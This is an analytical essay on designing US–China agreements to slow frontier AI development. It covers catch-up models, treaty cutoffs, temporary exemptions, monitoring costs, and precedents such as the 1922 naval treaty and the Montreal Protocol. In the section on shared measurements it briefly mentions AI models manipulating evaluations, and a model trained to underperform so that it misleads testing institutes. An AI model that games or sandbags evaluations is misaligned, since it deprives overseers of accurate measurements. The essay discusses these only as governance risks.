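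Parrack doubts that a slower pace would hurt the United States much, given its advantage in compute. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those delays. American labs are also poorly protected against foreign spies. If China can steal a model or copy its methods, much of the lead could disappear suddenly, however fast the labs are moving. Parrack proposes slowing research while companies keep deploying AI, which preserves much more of the American advantage than switching off the data centres.

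### Why both can be sincere

The leader and the follower can both sincerely see a freeze as a loss, because each compares it with the future it expects without one. The leader expects to pull further ahead, and the follower expects to catch up.

Suppose a freeze would give the leader 60% of the influence over advanced AI and the follower 40%. The leader thinks racing would bring it 70%, and the follower thinks racing would bring it 50%. These expectations add up to 120%, so at least one government is too optimistic, but each can sincerely believe that the freeze would leave it 10 points worse off.

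Both might still sign if they believed racing was dangerous enough. If a race has probability p of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and a freeze has no such risk, the leader prefers the freeze when (1 − p) × 70 < 60, or p above about 14%. The follower prefers it when (1 − p) × 50 < 40, or p above 20%. Shared fear of AI can therefore lead them to agree to a freeze even if they still disagree about who would have won.

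The two governments may also be looking at different gaps, and each could be right about its own. American officials usually measure their lead in months of capability, and a badly monitored pause could erode that lead. Chinese officials complain about a shortage of chips, which a training ban would leave in place.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

No frontier company has stopped long enough to show how quickly others would catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) addresses the question with a mathematical model. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (learning from the leader's work). Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, so it slows as the gap narrows.

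For example, suppose the leader is six units ahead and the follower gains one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. At a constant speed it would draw level six months after the leader stopped. But when the gap has fallen to three units, diffusion adds only 0.4 a month, and near the end the follower has little but its own research. The time it needs is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

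where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Here δ is 0.8 ÷ 6 = 0.133 and u is 4, which gives about 12 months, twice the apparent lead.

Gan's full calibration, in which research also speeds up over time, has the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated it as the amount of diffusion that would make AI Futures Project's judgements of the lag and the catch-up time consistent. In the simpler formula, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

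*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) offers some evidence for the lag, citing Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. There is no comparable evidence for the catch-up time.

If the numbers are roughly right, the leader has more room to slow down than Bessent suggests. It could stop unilaterally for a year before the follower caught up. It could also keep its lead indefinitely by devoting just 0.86% of its compute to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed in the model. This is because diffusion stops when the two are level and the follower's own research is slow. At that pace, however, the leader would have almost no time to react if the follower sped up.

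Gan also considers a three-year pause in which the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits until the end. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen model. The leader then restarts with the compute it has accumulated, passes the follower again and still reaches AI that outperforms top human experts first, in month 39.6. The gap in resources for resuming development therefore matters more in this case than the gap in capability. This offers some reassurance to a leader that fears losing its place, but it also supports the follower's suspicion that it would come second after a freeze even if it briefly caught up.

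### Why the agreement has a clock

Under a mutual pause, neither side's models improve, so the gap in capability stays the same. Gan assumes that compute still doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips and needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. That leaves the leader less time to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

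Gan then asks when both countries would choose to comply. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time, but only 1.0 if it is caught in time, because the race resumes. If the chance of being caught in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is less than the 2.5 from pausing if q is at least 32%.

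Inspectors need to reach that 32% before the follower catches up, so they must work harder as the catch-up time shrinks. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and w the months available. Deterrence requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing together rather than racing. The two conditions can both hold only if

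w ≥ 0.383 × 27 ÷ 1.5 = 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 | 1.0 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating but would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side. Plan A's pause, by comparison, lasts five years.

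Gan chose most of the inputs that determine this date. They include the growth of compute, the cost of monitoring, a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats, and an immediate restart once a country catches the other cheating. The values of cooperating, racing and cheating are assumptions too, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control behind them. The dates show how the conditions interact and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. They move a great deal when the inputs change:

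| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Leader would win 60% | 2.9 |
| Follower has as much compute, still six months behind | Never holds |

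Gan's follower is also weaker than China appears to be. At equal capability, its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with a ninth of the leader's compute should reach about 33% of the leader's pace. In the model, cooperation ends in month 8 if the follower's pace is 27% of the leader's, and in month 2.5 if it is 42%. Parrack's ratio therefore implies a much shorter agreement than the headline date.

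The model partly supports McGuire's case for a wider lead. If the follower's research is slowed, or the leader protects its methods so that less diffuses, the follower takes longer to catch up, which leaves more time to respond. But when the leader expects to win more of a race, its rival has less to gain from cooperating, as the 55% and 60% rows show. Gan varies these factors separately, so the results don't show whether a wider lead would make an agreement last longer overall.

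Freezing compute growth as well would keep the catch-up time from shrinking, but it would also lock in the chip gap, which the follower objects to most. An agreement that is easier to police could therefore be harder for China to accept.

Greater danger from AI does not always help cooperation either. The example assumes a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, whereas Gan's underlying scenario gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by restarting the race, so the follower has no reason to fear its threat to restart. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat believable by making racing less dangerous, but cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

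### The Washington Naval Treaty and the battleship Mutsu

A treaty signed in February 1922 ranked the great powers' navies, and the ranking lasted 14 years. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new battleships that they could barely afford. On 12 November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap. The resulting treaty limited the total tonnage of the three countries' capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3, with Japan's share the smallest of the three. France and Italy accepted still smaller shares.

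Hughes based the ratio on existing strength, so it depended on how ships were counted. The Americans counted unfinished ships, of which they had many, and put Japan at about 60% of their own strength. Japanese experts preferred a count that gave about 70%. Their planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would need to be 1.5 times as strong as the defenders. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong (10 ÷ 7), which was not quite enough, but at 60% it would be 1.67 times as strong, which was.

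The hardest dispute was over the Mutsu, a ship the Japanese had paid for partly with donations from schoolchildren. Hughes had listed it among the unfinished ships to scrap, and the Americans considered it about 98% complete. The Japanese delegates replied that the navy had commissioned it on 24 October, less than three weeks before the conference opened, and insisted on keeping it.

Japan had begun the Mutsu in 1918, so it did not build the ship to qualify under the treaty. The yard may have hurried the last stages, because governments had known since the summer that a conference was coming. But Hughes kept his list secret until the opening day, so nobody in Tokyo could have known that completion would determine whether a ship could be kept. The dispute is mainly an example of a party contesting, after the cutoff, which ships counted as complete.

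Japan won the argument and scrapped an older battleship, the Settsu, instead. To restore the balance, the United States finished two battleships that Hughes had offered to scrap, and Britain gained permission to build two new ones. Both gave up older vessels in return. The three navies thus ended up with five modern battleships that the opening plan would have ruled out. The exemption for one ship also raised the eventual tonnage limits by 5%, from 500,000 to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan, which kept the ratio at 5:5:3.

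Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the 60% limit partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. He also thought Japan could not afford a race against a much richer country. His naval adviser, Kato Kanji, was furious and is said to have declared that war with America began that day. The two men disagreed about how Japan would have fared without the treaty, much as people now disagree about whether China would catch up without a freeze.

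Mahmood argues that strategic arms treaties between two countries have succeeded only when the two were equals, or when the weaker one accepted a disadvantage because it could not win. Japan was in the weaker position in 1922, although its treaty had five members. The United States also gave up unfinished ships that might have made its battle fleet the largest in the world, but Congress probably would not have paid for them all.

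The treaty limited the size of individual cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in building cruisers instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller ships. It gave Japan 60% of the American total in heavy cruisers, about 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers considered this a betrayal, and a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi that November. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of new talks after the other powers refused its demand for a common upper limit.

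Historians differ on how much of this the ratio caused. Sadao Asada, in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), emphasises the struggle within the Japanese navy, where Kato Kanji's followers treated 70% as beyond question and the lower figure as a humiliation. Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) likewise attributes much of the slide towards war to the admirals' determination to escape the limits. Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), puts more weight on the political settlement that accompanied the naval limits in 1922. On that view, the limits could not last once the powers no longer agreed over China and the Pacific.

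The ratio probably did not cause Japan's exit on its own. Japan accepted it for more than a decade, and it was less severe than it looked because the United States built fewer ships than the treaties allowed until the mid-1930s. But it gave the treaty's opponents a grievance the public could easily understand. Their demand for a common upper limit suggests that they objected to inferior status as well as to having fewer ships. For AI, the case suggests that a follower can accept a fixed second place for years while its leaders think a race would go worse, but that the arrangement is in danger once they stop believing that.

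### Whether leading labs want to shut out rivals

Critics have made a similar charge against the companies that called for a slower pace. They say a slowdown could consolidate the power of the frontier labs just as many others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). David Sacks, who suspects the labs of wanting rules that suit incumbents, said they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they thought it was dangerous.

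The commercial logic is plausible. 정 (2026) explains in *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* that slower competition would let companies spend less on training while still earning money from existing products, which would help firms preparing to go public. Large firms might also shape the safety standards, which startups with less money and fewer staff would find harder to meet. A $50 million audit would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million.

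The labs' main answer is that none of them can slow down alone. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as facing a prisoner's dilemma and notes that both were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion. AI stocks fell after the September statements because investors reacted badly to the idea of a slowdown. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in 11 months. A company that has agreed to pay for that much compute has a strong reason to use it, so a freeze would not simply save it money.

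Sacks suggested that the labs agree among themselves, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors to restrict output together. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement and acknowledged this problem. The large labs have therefore sought an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and want the companies to hold their safety talks under a different arrangement. Their suspicion is reasonable, because rivals who meet to agree on training fewer models could easily use the meeting to agree on prices or on how to treat newcomers.

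The evidence about motives is mixed. Axios reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. He therefore had no stake in shutting out Anthropic's rivals. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points out that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. That is evidence against its sincerity about safety, but also against a plan to burden smaller rivals, who would find audits more expensive. Zvi quotes a count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed the July statement, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind lab. This could reflect a leader protecting its position, or Anthropic having hired people who worry about AI.

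*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day at the start of December. Whatever their reasons, the effect on competition depends on the terms of the limits. If every company had to stop improving its models at once, the present gaps in capability would remain. A common ceiling at the leader's level would let the others catch up, and the leader would lose its technical advantage while keeping its customers, data and chips. A licence that only established companies could obtain, or an exemption that let them set the rules together, would protect them even after a rival had built a better model.

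## Designing triggers that reduce both racing and lock-in

An agreement that exempts existing AI models has to set a cutoff date for which models count as existing. If the date is in the past, nobody can rush to beat it, but whoever was ahead then stays ahead. A future date gives the follower time to catch up, but also gives everyone a reason to hurry. Governments could instead apply the new limit to old models too. Last-minute models and old leads would then be worth little, but the leader would give up the most and might refuse to sign.

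Negotiators in other fields have found ways to soften this trade-off. Few of them are free, and several work against one another.

### Taking away the reward for hurrying

A backdated cutoff is the simplest remedy for an early rush. It worked for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and for the 1986 CFC baseline, whereas a fishery's control date is only a warning. International law allows a backdated cutoff if the drafters are explicit. Under Article 28 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty does not bind a party with respect to acts that took place before the treaty entered into force for that party, unless the parties intended otherwise.

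In AI, a backdated cutoff requires proof of a model's age, because a developer could otherwise finish a model in June and claim it existed in March. Governments could require developers to file a digital fingerprint of each large model, a short code that changes if any number in the model changes. A fingerprint filed by the cutoff date proves that the model existed by then. The main drawback of backdating is lock-in, but it is also hard on a developer that had already paid for most of a training run when governments announced the date.

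Short notice makes hurrying more expensive. In the earlier training-run example, cutting the notice from twelve months to six would mean that hurrying is justified only if the chance of an exemption is at least 72%, up from 18%. The US government gave only four days' notice of its November 2026 rule on chips used abroad, although Chinese companies had been expecting something like it.

Treaties can rarely surprise anyone, because negotiations give advance notice. Inspectors also need time to prepare. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about AI Futures Project's proposal, estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Governments could still keep the exact threshold secret until the last moment, as Hughes did with his list of ships.

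Limits on use directly cancel gains made before the limits took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans possessing chemical weapons as well as producing them, so a country gained nothing by stockpiling them first. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both had agreed to do so partly because they no longer thought the weapons were worth much, whereas the leading AI powers consider their best models valuable.

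The MIRI draft does the opposite and preserves access to current AI applications. An intermediate rule would let owners of exempt models keep serving ordinary customers but forbid them to use the models for AI research. If half of a model's value to its developer comes from helping to build the next one, this rule halves the reward for finishing the model early. Inspectors would have to monitor what data centres run as well as what they train, and the rule could do little about models that people have already downloaded.

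### Standing still during the talks

A standstill on AI training should start on the day governments announce it. The American and Soviet standstill on nuclear tests lasted almost three years, but it set off a rush of testing before it began. The two countries later followed limits on long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty in force. They signed the SALT II agreement in 1979, and although the US Senate never approved it, each government said it would respect the agreement's limits as long as the other did. The United States deliberately exceeded them in late 1986.

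Signing a treaty already creates a weak legal standstill. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, unless this is unduly delayed. China is a party to the convention. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

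A signatory can end its duty under Article 18 by making clear that it will not join the treaty, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It is also hard to decide which acts would defeat a treaty's purpose. Laying landmines just before a ban does harm, but the ban can still take effect afterwards. One large training run before an AI treaty raises the same difficulty. If the treaty exempts every model finished before it enters into force, a developer can argue that the text permits the runs that Article 18 might otherwise forbid.

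Article 18 deliberately does not apply while governments are still negotiating. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, had proposed to bind states once they agreed to negotiate. The record of the United Nations' *19th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968) shows many delegates objecting. The British delegate thought the rule would be virtually impossible to apply. The Greek delegate asked whether "talks about talks" would count as negotiations, and feared that states would become wary of negotiating at all. The Dutch delegate defended the proposal, arguing that a state that saw no hope of agreement could regain its freedom by ending the talks.

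The committee deleted the clause at its next meeting, as a delegate recalled in the United Nations' *Twenty-sixth meeting* (1968). The American and Chinese governments would therefore have to agree on a standstill separately. The Greek delegate's worry still applies, because an automatic standstill might make the two governments less willing to talk, and neither has said whether its AI dialogue is a negotiation.

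Once governments have signed a treaty, they can apply it provisionally. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) explains that this creates a binding obligation before the treaty enters into force, and that it is useful when a matter is urgent or the parties want to build trust. Governments can also provisionally apply only part of a treaty, as the conventions on landmines and the arms trade allow. In September 2013 Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention at once, a month before the convention entered into force for it, and no member objected.

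In an AI treaty, governments could provisionally apply the training cap and the duty to report large runs from the day of signature, and wait until ratification to set up the governing council and its budget. They might first need domestic laws that let them stop a private company's training run. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join.

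Provisional terms can also last much longer than planned. Countries began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally in 1948, with an exemption for existing laws that conflicted with it. The permanent organisation, the World Trade Organization, was not established until 1995, and even then the United States kept its exemption for a 1920 law that reserves domestic shipping for American-built vessels.

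### Measurements that no party controls alone

A party that can alter the measurement a trigger depends on can choose when the trigger takes effect. The International Pacific Halibut Commission has a similar problem because fishermen can misreport their catches. It therefore also charters boats to fish at fixed stations and uses the results, which misreporting can't change, to estimate the stock.

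*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps would slow or pause when the signs appear. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate evaluations, or an unusual increase in chip use. This would start the slowdown before a dangerous capability arrived. But a company can influence most of these signs. It could, for example, spread its computing over more sites or give researchers nominal credit for work that AI had done.

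Governments could limit the effect of a misreported score by having three institutes test each model, one from each country and one from elsewhere, and using the middle score. If the true score is 96 and the leading country's institute reports 100 to bring on an early freeze, the middle score stays near 96. A developer that trained its model to underperform could still mislead all three institutes, so they would need enough access to retrain the model.

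Shared measurements can also increase risk. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models what happens when rivals' capabilities are revealed. It finds that states have less reason to cut corners on safety if they learn they are far apart, but more reason if they learn they are almost level. Inspectors could reduce the the second effect by announcing only whether anyone had crossed the threshold. Outside measurement stops parties from moving the trigger, but they can still forecast it and hurry to get ahead of it.

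### Exemptions that run out

A temporary exemption protects people from a sudden loss but gives them little reason to race to qualify for it. When Los Angeles barred certain businesses from residential districts, it gave existing ones five years to leave, and in 1954 a California court upheld this rule against a plumbing-supply business.

In the earlier example of a long ban, the developer earned 1 a month from an exempt model, put the chance of a ban at 20% and had to pay 15 to finish in time. Hurrying was worthwhile only if the exempt model would earn more than 75, because 0.2 × 75 = 15. An exemption shorter than 75 months would therefore have stopped the rush.

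Holders of exempt models will press for extensions as the exemption's end approaches, and the EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules days before they were due to begin will encourage them. A treaty could make extensions harder to obtain by requiring every party to approve them, including those with no exempt models. Governments would also have to help hospitals and companies that rely on an exempt model to replace it before the exemption ends.

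Heavier duties make an exemption less attractive while it lasts. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries that declared stockpiles to pay for destroying them and, in principle, for the inspections, although other governments paid part of Russia's bill. The owner of an exempt AI model might have to run it only in inspected data centres, pay the inspectors, leave it unimproved and accept full liability for any harm it causes. If these duties cancel out the benefit of the exemption, nobody will race to qualify. But an owner may then prefer to hide the model, so the duties have to be light enough that declaring it is clearly better than hiding it and risking getting caught.

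### Letting the follower catch up

Converging allowances start from what each party has and move in steps towards equal shares. Campaigners proposed this for carbon dioxide in the 1990s under the name "contraction and convergence", but governments never adopted it as a formula.

Suppose an AI agreement limits computing capacity, and the leader starts with 90 units and the follower with 10. If 4 units of allowance move from the leader to the follower each year, they are equal after ten years. This also weakens the incentive to race for a larger baseline. Under a 20-year agreement with fixed shares, one extra unit in the baseline year is worth 20 unit-years of computing. If its effect instead shrinks each year by a tenth of the original amount, it is worth only 5.5 unit-years (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 and so on down to 0.1).

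Rising allowances don't necessarily close the gap between parties. A US chip export rule, since withdrawn, let companies headquartered in a middle group of countries buy up to 100,000 H100-equivalent chips by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. According to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, the limit was designed to keep those countries at least twelve months behind.

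Plan A would instead hold both countries to the same rising capability ceiling. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China would welcome this, because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States would give up its lead, which the scenario makes easier by assuming an unusually wise American president.

Catching up can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technology, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower holds back from deployment unless it catches up with the leader. An agreement that helps the follower catch up therefore has to restrict deployment too, or it may produce a second state willing to take the risk.

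Governments that can't agree on a final ranking can instead schedule dates to reopen the agreement. The Montreal Protocol's parties review the science at least every four years, and they don't need new ratifications to tighten the cuts for gases already covered. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities among both developing and industrial countries. The 1987 text required industrial countries only to halve their CFC use, but by 1992 the parties had agreed to end almost all of it by 1996.

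Periodic reviews may not work if the leader can block changes. The International Monetary Fund reviews its members' voting shares at least every five years, but changes need 85% of the votes and the United States has more than 15%. A modest increase in China's share, agreed in 2010, took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. The review that ended in 2023 raised every member's contribution by half and left the shares as they were.

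Each reopening also creates another date to race towards. If negotiators in year five will base new shares on the chips each country has then, countries will buy chips in year four. Governments could avoid this by settling the formula at the start and basing it on something that chip purchases don't change, such as population or past compliance.

### Paying for restraint

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for combining unequal terms with payment. In 1987 it gave developing countries with low CFC use ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out, partly because they would have had to buy more expensive substitutes for gases that richer countries had used freely for decades. In June 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in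 1992. Developing countries ended almost all their CFC use by 2010, 14 years after the industrial countries.

The fund pays the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory costs 10 to build for CFCs and 13 for a substitute, the fund pays the difference of 3. Developing and industrial countries have an equal number of seats on its executive committee, and neither group can outvote the other. The protocol also recognises that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on receiving the money and technology, which gives them a much firmer claim than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament gave its members.

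Paying companies to convert factories can also start a race, because a company might build a factory just to be paid to convert it. In July 1995 the committee therefore decided not to pay for converting capacity installed after 25 July. For HFCs, the parties set an eligibility cutoff of 1 January 2020 for China's group. Chinese companies that built new plants in 2021 couldn't expect money to convert them, but output from those plants still counted towards their quotas.

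The fund had an easier task than an AI fund would have, because chemical companies could offer substitutes for CFCs and a country lost little power by switching. A government that wants advanced AI for military reasons can't buy an equivalent with cash. It might value chips, access to the leader's models or technical help more than cash.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would check how countries regulate frontier AI and promote access to its benefits. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. This offer would appeal most to countries without their own chip factories, and China would have less reason to accept it if it learned to make enough good chips itself.

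*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies when the leader in a dangerous technology could keep a follower out of the race by sharing knowledge. In the model, each side decides in every period whether to do research. Discoveries arrive at random, and research sometimes causes accidents that harm both sides. The follower agrees to stop its research, and in return the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side breaks this bargain, the race resumes permanently.

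When the stakes are high, this works only if the follower is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. In one numerical case, both sides cooperate if the follower is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the follower would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries because the follower hardly threatens it.

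Sharing knowledge sometimes persuades the follower to stop racing when cash would not. If the leader only pays the follower to stay out, the gap grows until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. In other cases, Stafford and Trager find that only payment works.

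The bargain compensates the follower for lock-in but does not end it, because the gap stays constant and the leader is sure to reach the decisive breakthrough first. A government that objects to permanent second place might still refuse. Shared knowledge can also help the follower build what it promised not to build. There is some evidence that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty appears to have made them less likely to do so.

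### Two states six months apart

Suppose two states sign a treaty that caps the compute of new training runs starting one year after signature. One point on a model's score represents a month of ordinary progress. The leader's best model scores 30 and the follower's 24, while new models trained under the cap can reach only 18 if algorithms don't improve. A state that races gains 1.5 points a month, partly by skipping safety tests.

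| Terms and conduct | Leader's best usable model | Follower's best usable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models finished before the cap are exempt; neither hurries | 42 | 36 | 6 |
| Same terms; only the leader hurries | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| Same terms; only the follower hurries | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Same terms; both hurry | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| The cap starts after three months; both hurry | 34.5 | 28.5 | 6 |
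| Only models finished by signature are exempt | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| No models are exempt | 18 | 18 | 0 |

With a future cutoff, each state improves its relative position by six points if it hurries, whatever the other does. If both hurry, the gap is the same as if neither had, but both have stronger and less tested models. A cutoff at signature prevents this and preserves the six-point gap. Refusing all exemptions closes the gap, but the leader loses 12 points and the follower only 6.

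Other remedies change this bargain in different ways:

| Remedy added | Effect on the leader | Effect on the follower | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the cap provisionally from signature | Stops larger runs now | Stops larger runs now | Time to set up inspections |
| Ban exempt models from AI research | Loses the use of the better research tool | Loses a weaker tool | The leader's consent |
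| End exemptions two years after the cap starts | Falls from 30 to 18 | Falls from 24 to 18 | The leader's consent |
| Let the follower train up to 30 | Keeps its model, loses its lead | Rises from 24 to 30 | The safety purpose of the cap |
| Reopen the terms in year five | May lose its advantage | May gain equal terms | Preventing a new rush |
| Sell the follower access to the leader's model | Earns money, risks copying | Can use a model scoring 30 | Export controls and secrecy |

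Backdating the cutoff to signature and applying the cap provisionally have the same effect on which models people may use, but they differ in what developers can learn. With backdating, a state can still train a bigger model and learn from it during the year before the cap starts, as long as it then withdraws the model. Provisional application prevents this by stopping the training.

If the leader insists on a future cutoff, a time limit on exemptions still helps. Suppose the treaty lasts ten years after the cap starts. Six extra points are worth 60 point-years with a permanent exemption and 12 with a two-year one. If the drawbacks of hurrying are equivalent to losing 20 point-years, a state will hurry only when the exemption is permanent.

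The choice between ending exemptions and letting the follower catch up depends on why the states chose a cap of 18. If models above that level are dangerous, both states should eventually give theirs up. If they chose 18 mainly because inspectors could enforce it, the leader would probably accept one supervised run that takes the follower to 30 more readily than losing its own model. But that run would leave the leader less time to respond if the follower then cheated, and Gan's model suggests that this could end cooperation early.

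A reasonable package would set the cutoff at signature, apply the cap provisionally from the same day and end the exemptions after two years. Until then, the follower could buy access to the exempt models. Each side would give up the models it expected to build during the coming year. The leader would keep a real advantage for three years in total, and the follower would know when that advantage was due to end. A leader that expected to pull far ahead without a treaty might still refuse.

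### When careful terms take too long

Terms like these take time to negotiate, and models keep improving in the meantime. Existing agreements also break down over time. Russia suspended the last American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. *Introducing Plan A* cites it as a reason to get the benefits of any AI deal within a decade or two.

The two-state example gives a rough idea of how much delay would be worthwhile. A treaty signed today with a future cutoff would leave the leader at 48 if both states hurried. A more careful treaty with a cutoff at signature would leave it at 30 plus whatever it gained during the extra talks. If both hurried throughout, the careful treaty would be better only if it took less than a year longer, because at 1.5 a month the leader would gain the 18 that separates the two outcomes in 12 months. This assumes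 the longer talks would succeed.

But the terms needn't all be settled at once. Negotiators can state a cutoff date in one sentence, while a fund or a formula for converging shares could take them years to work out. Belfield expects that building international AI institutions may take years or decades, but argues that governments can do it in small steps and have already taken the first ones. In Plan A, according to an independent *Executive summary*, the two governments declare their computing power, pause all new training, negotiate at length and only then resume. Semafor reports that the pause is meant to give the industry time to build some scaffolding for safe development.

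Agreeing on the cutoff first favours the leader, which can then delay talks on everything else, much as the nuclear-weapon states could delay disarmament talks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, criticises the plan for detailing how governments would make computing visible but including no procedures for deciding what to do next. Without such procedures, a follower that had agreed to the cutoff would have to rely on the leader's goodwill.

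The first, short agreement could reduce this risk by specifying what happens if the later talks fail. If the exemptions lapse after two years unless both states agree otherwise, the leader has the most to lose from delay, so it has a reason to negotiate. If the whole standstill lapses instead, both states are free to race again, and the one with more idle chips may prefer to wait.
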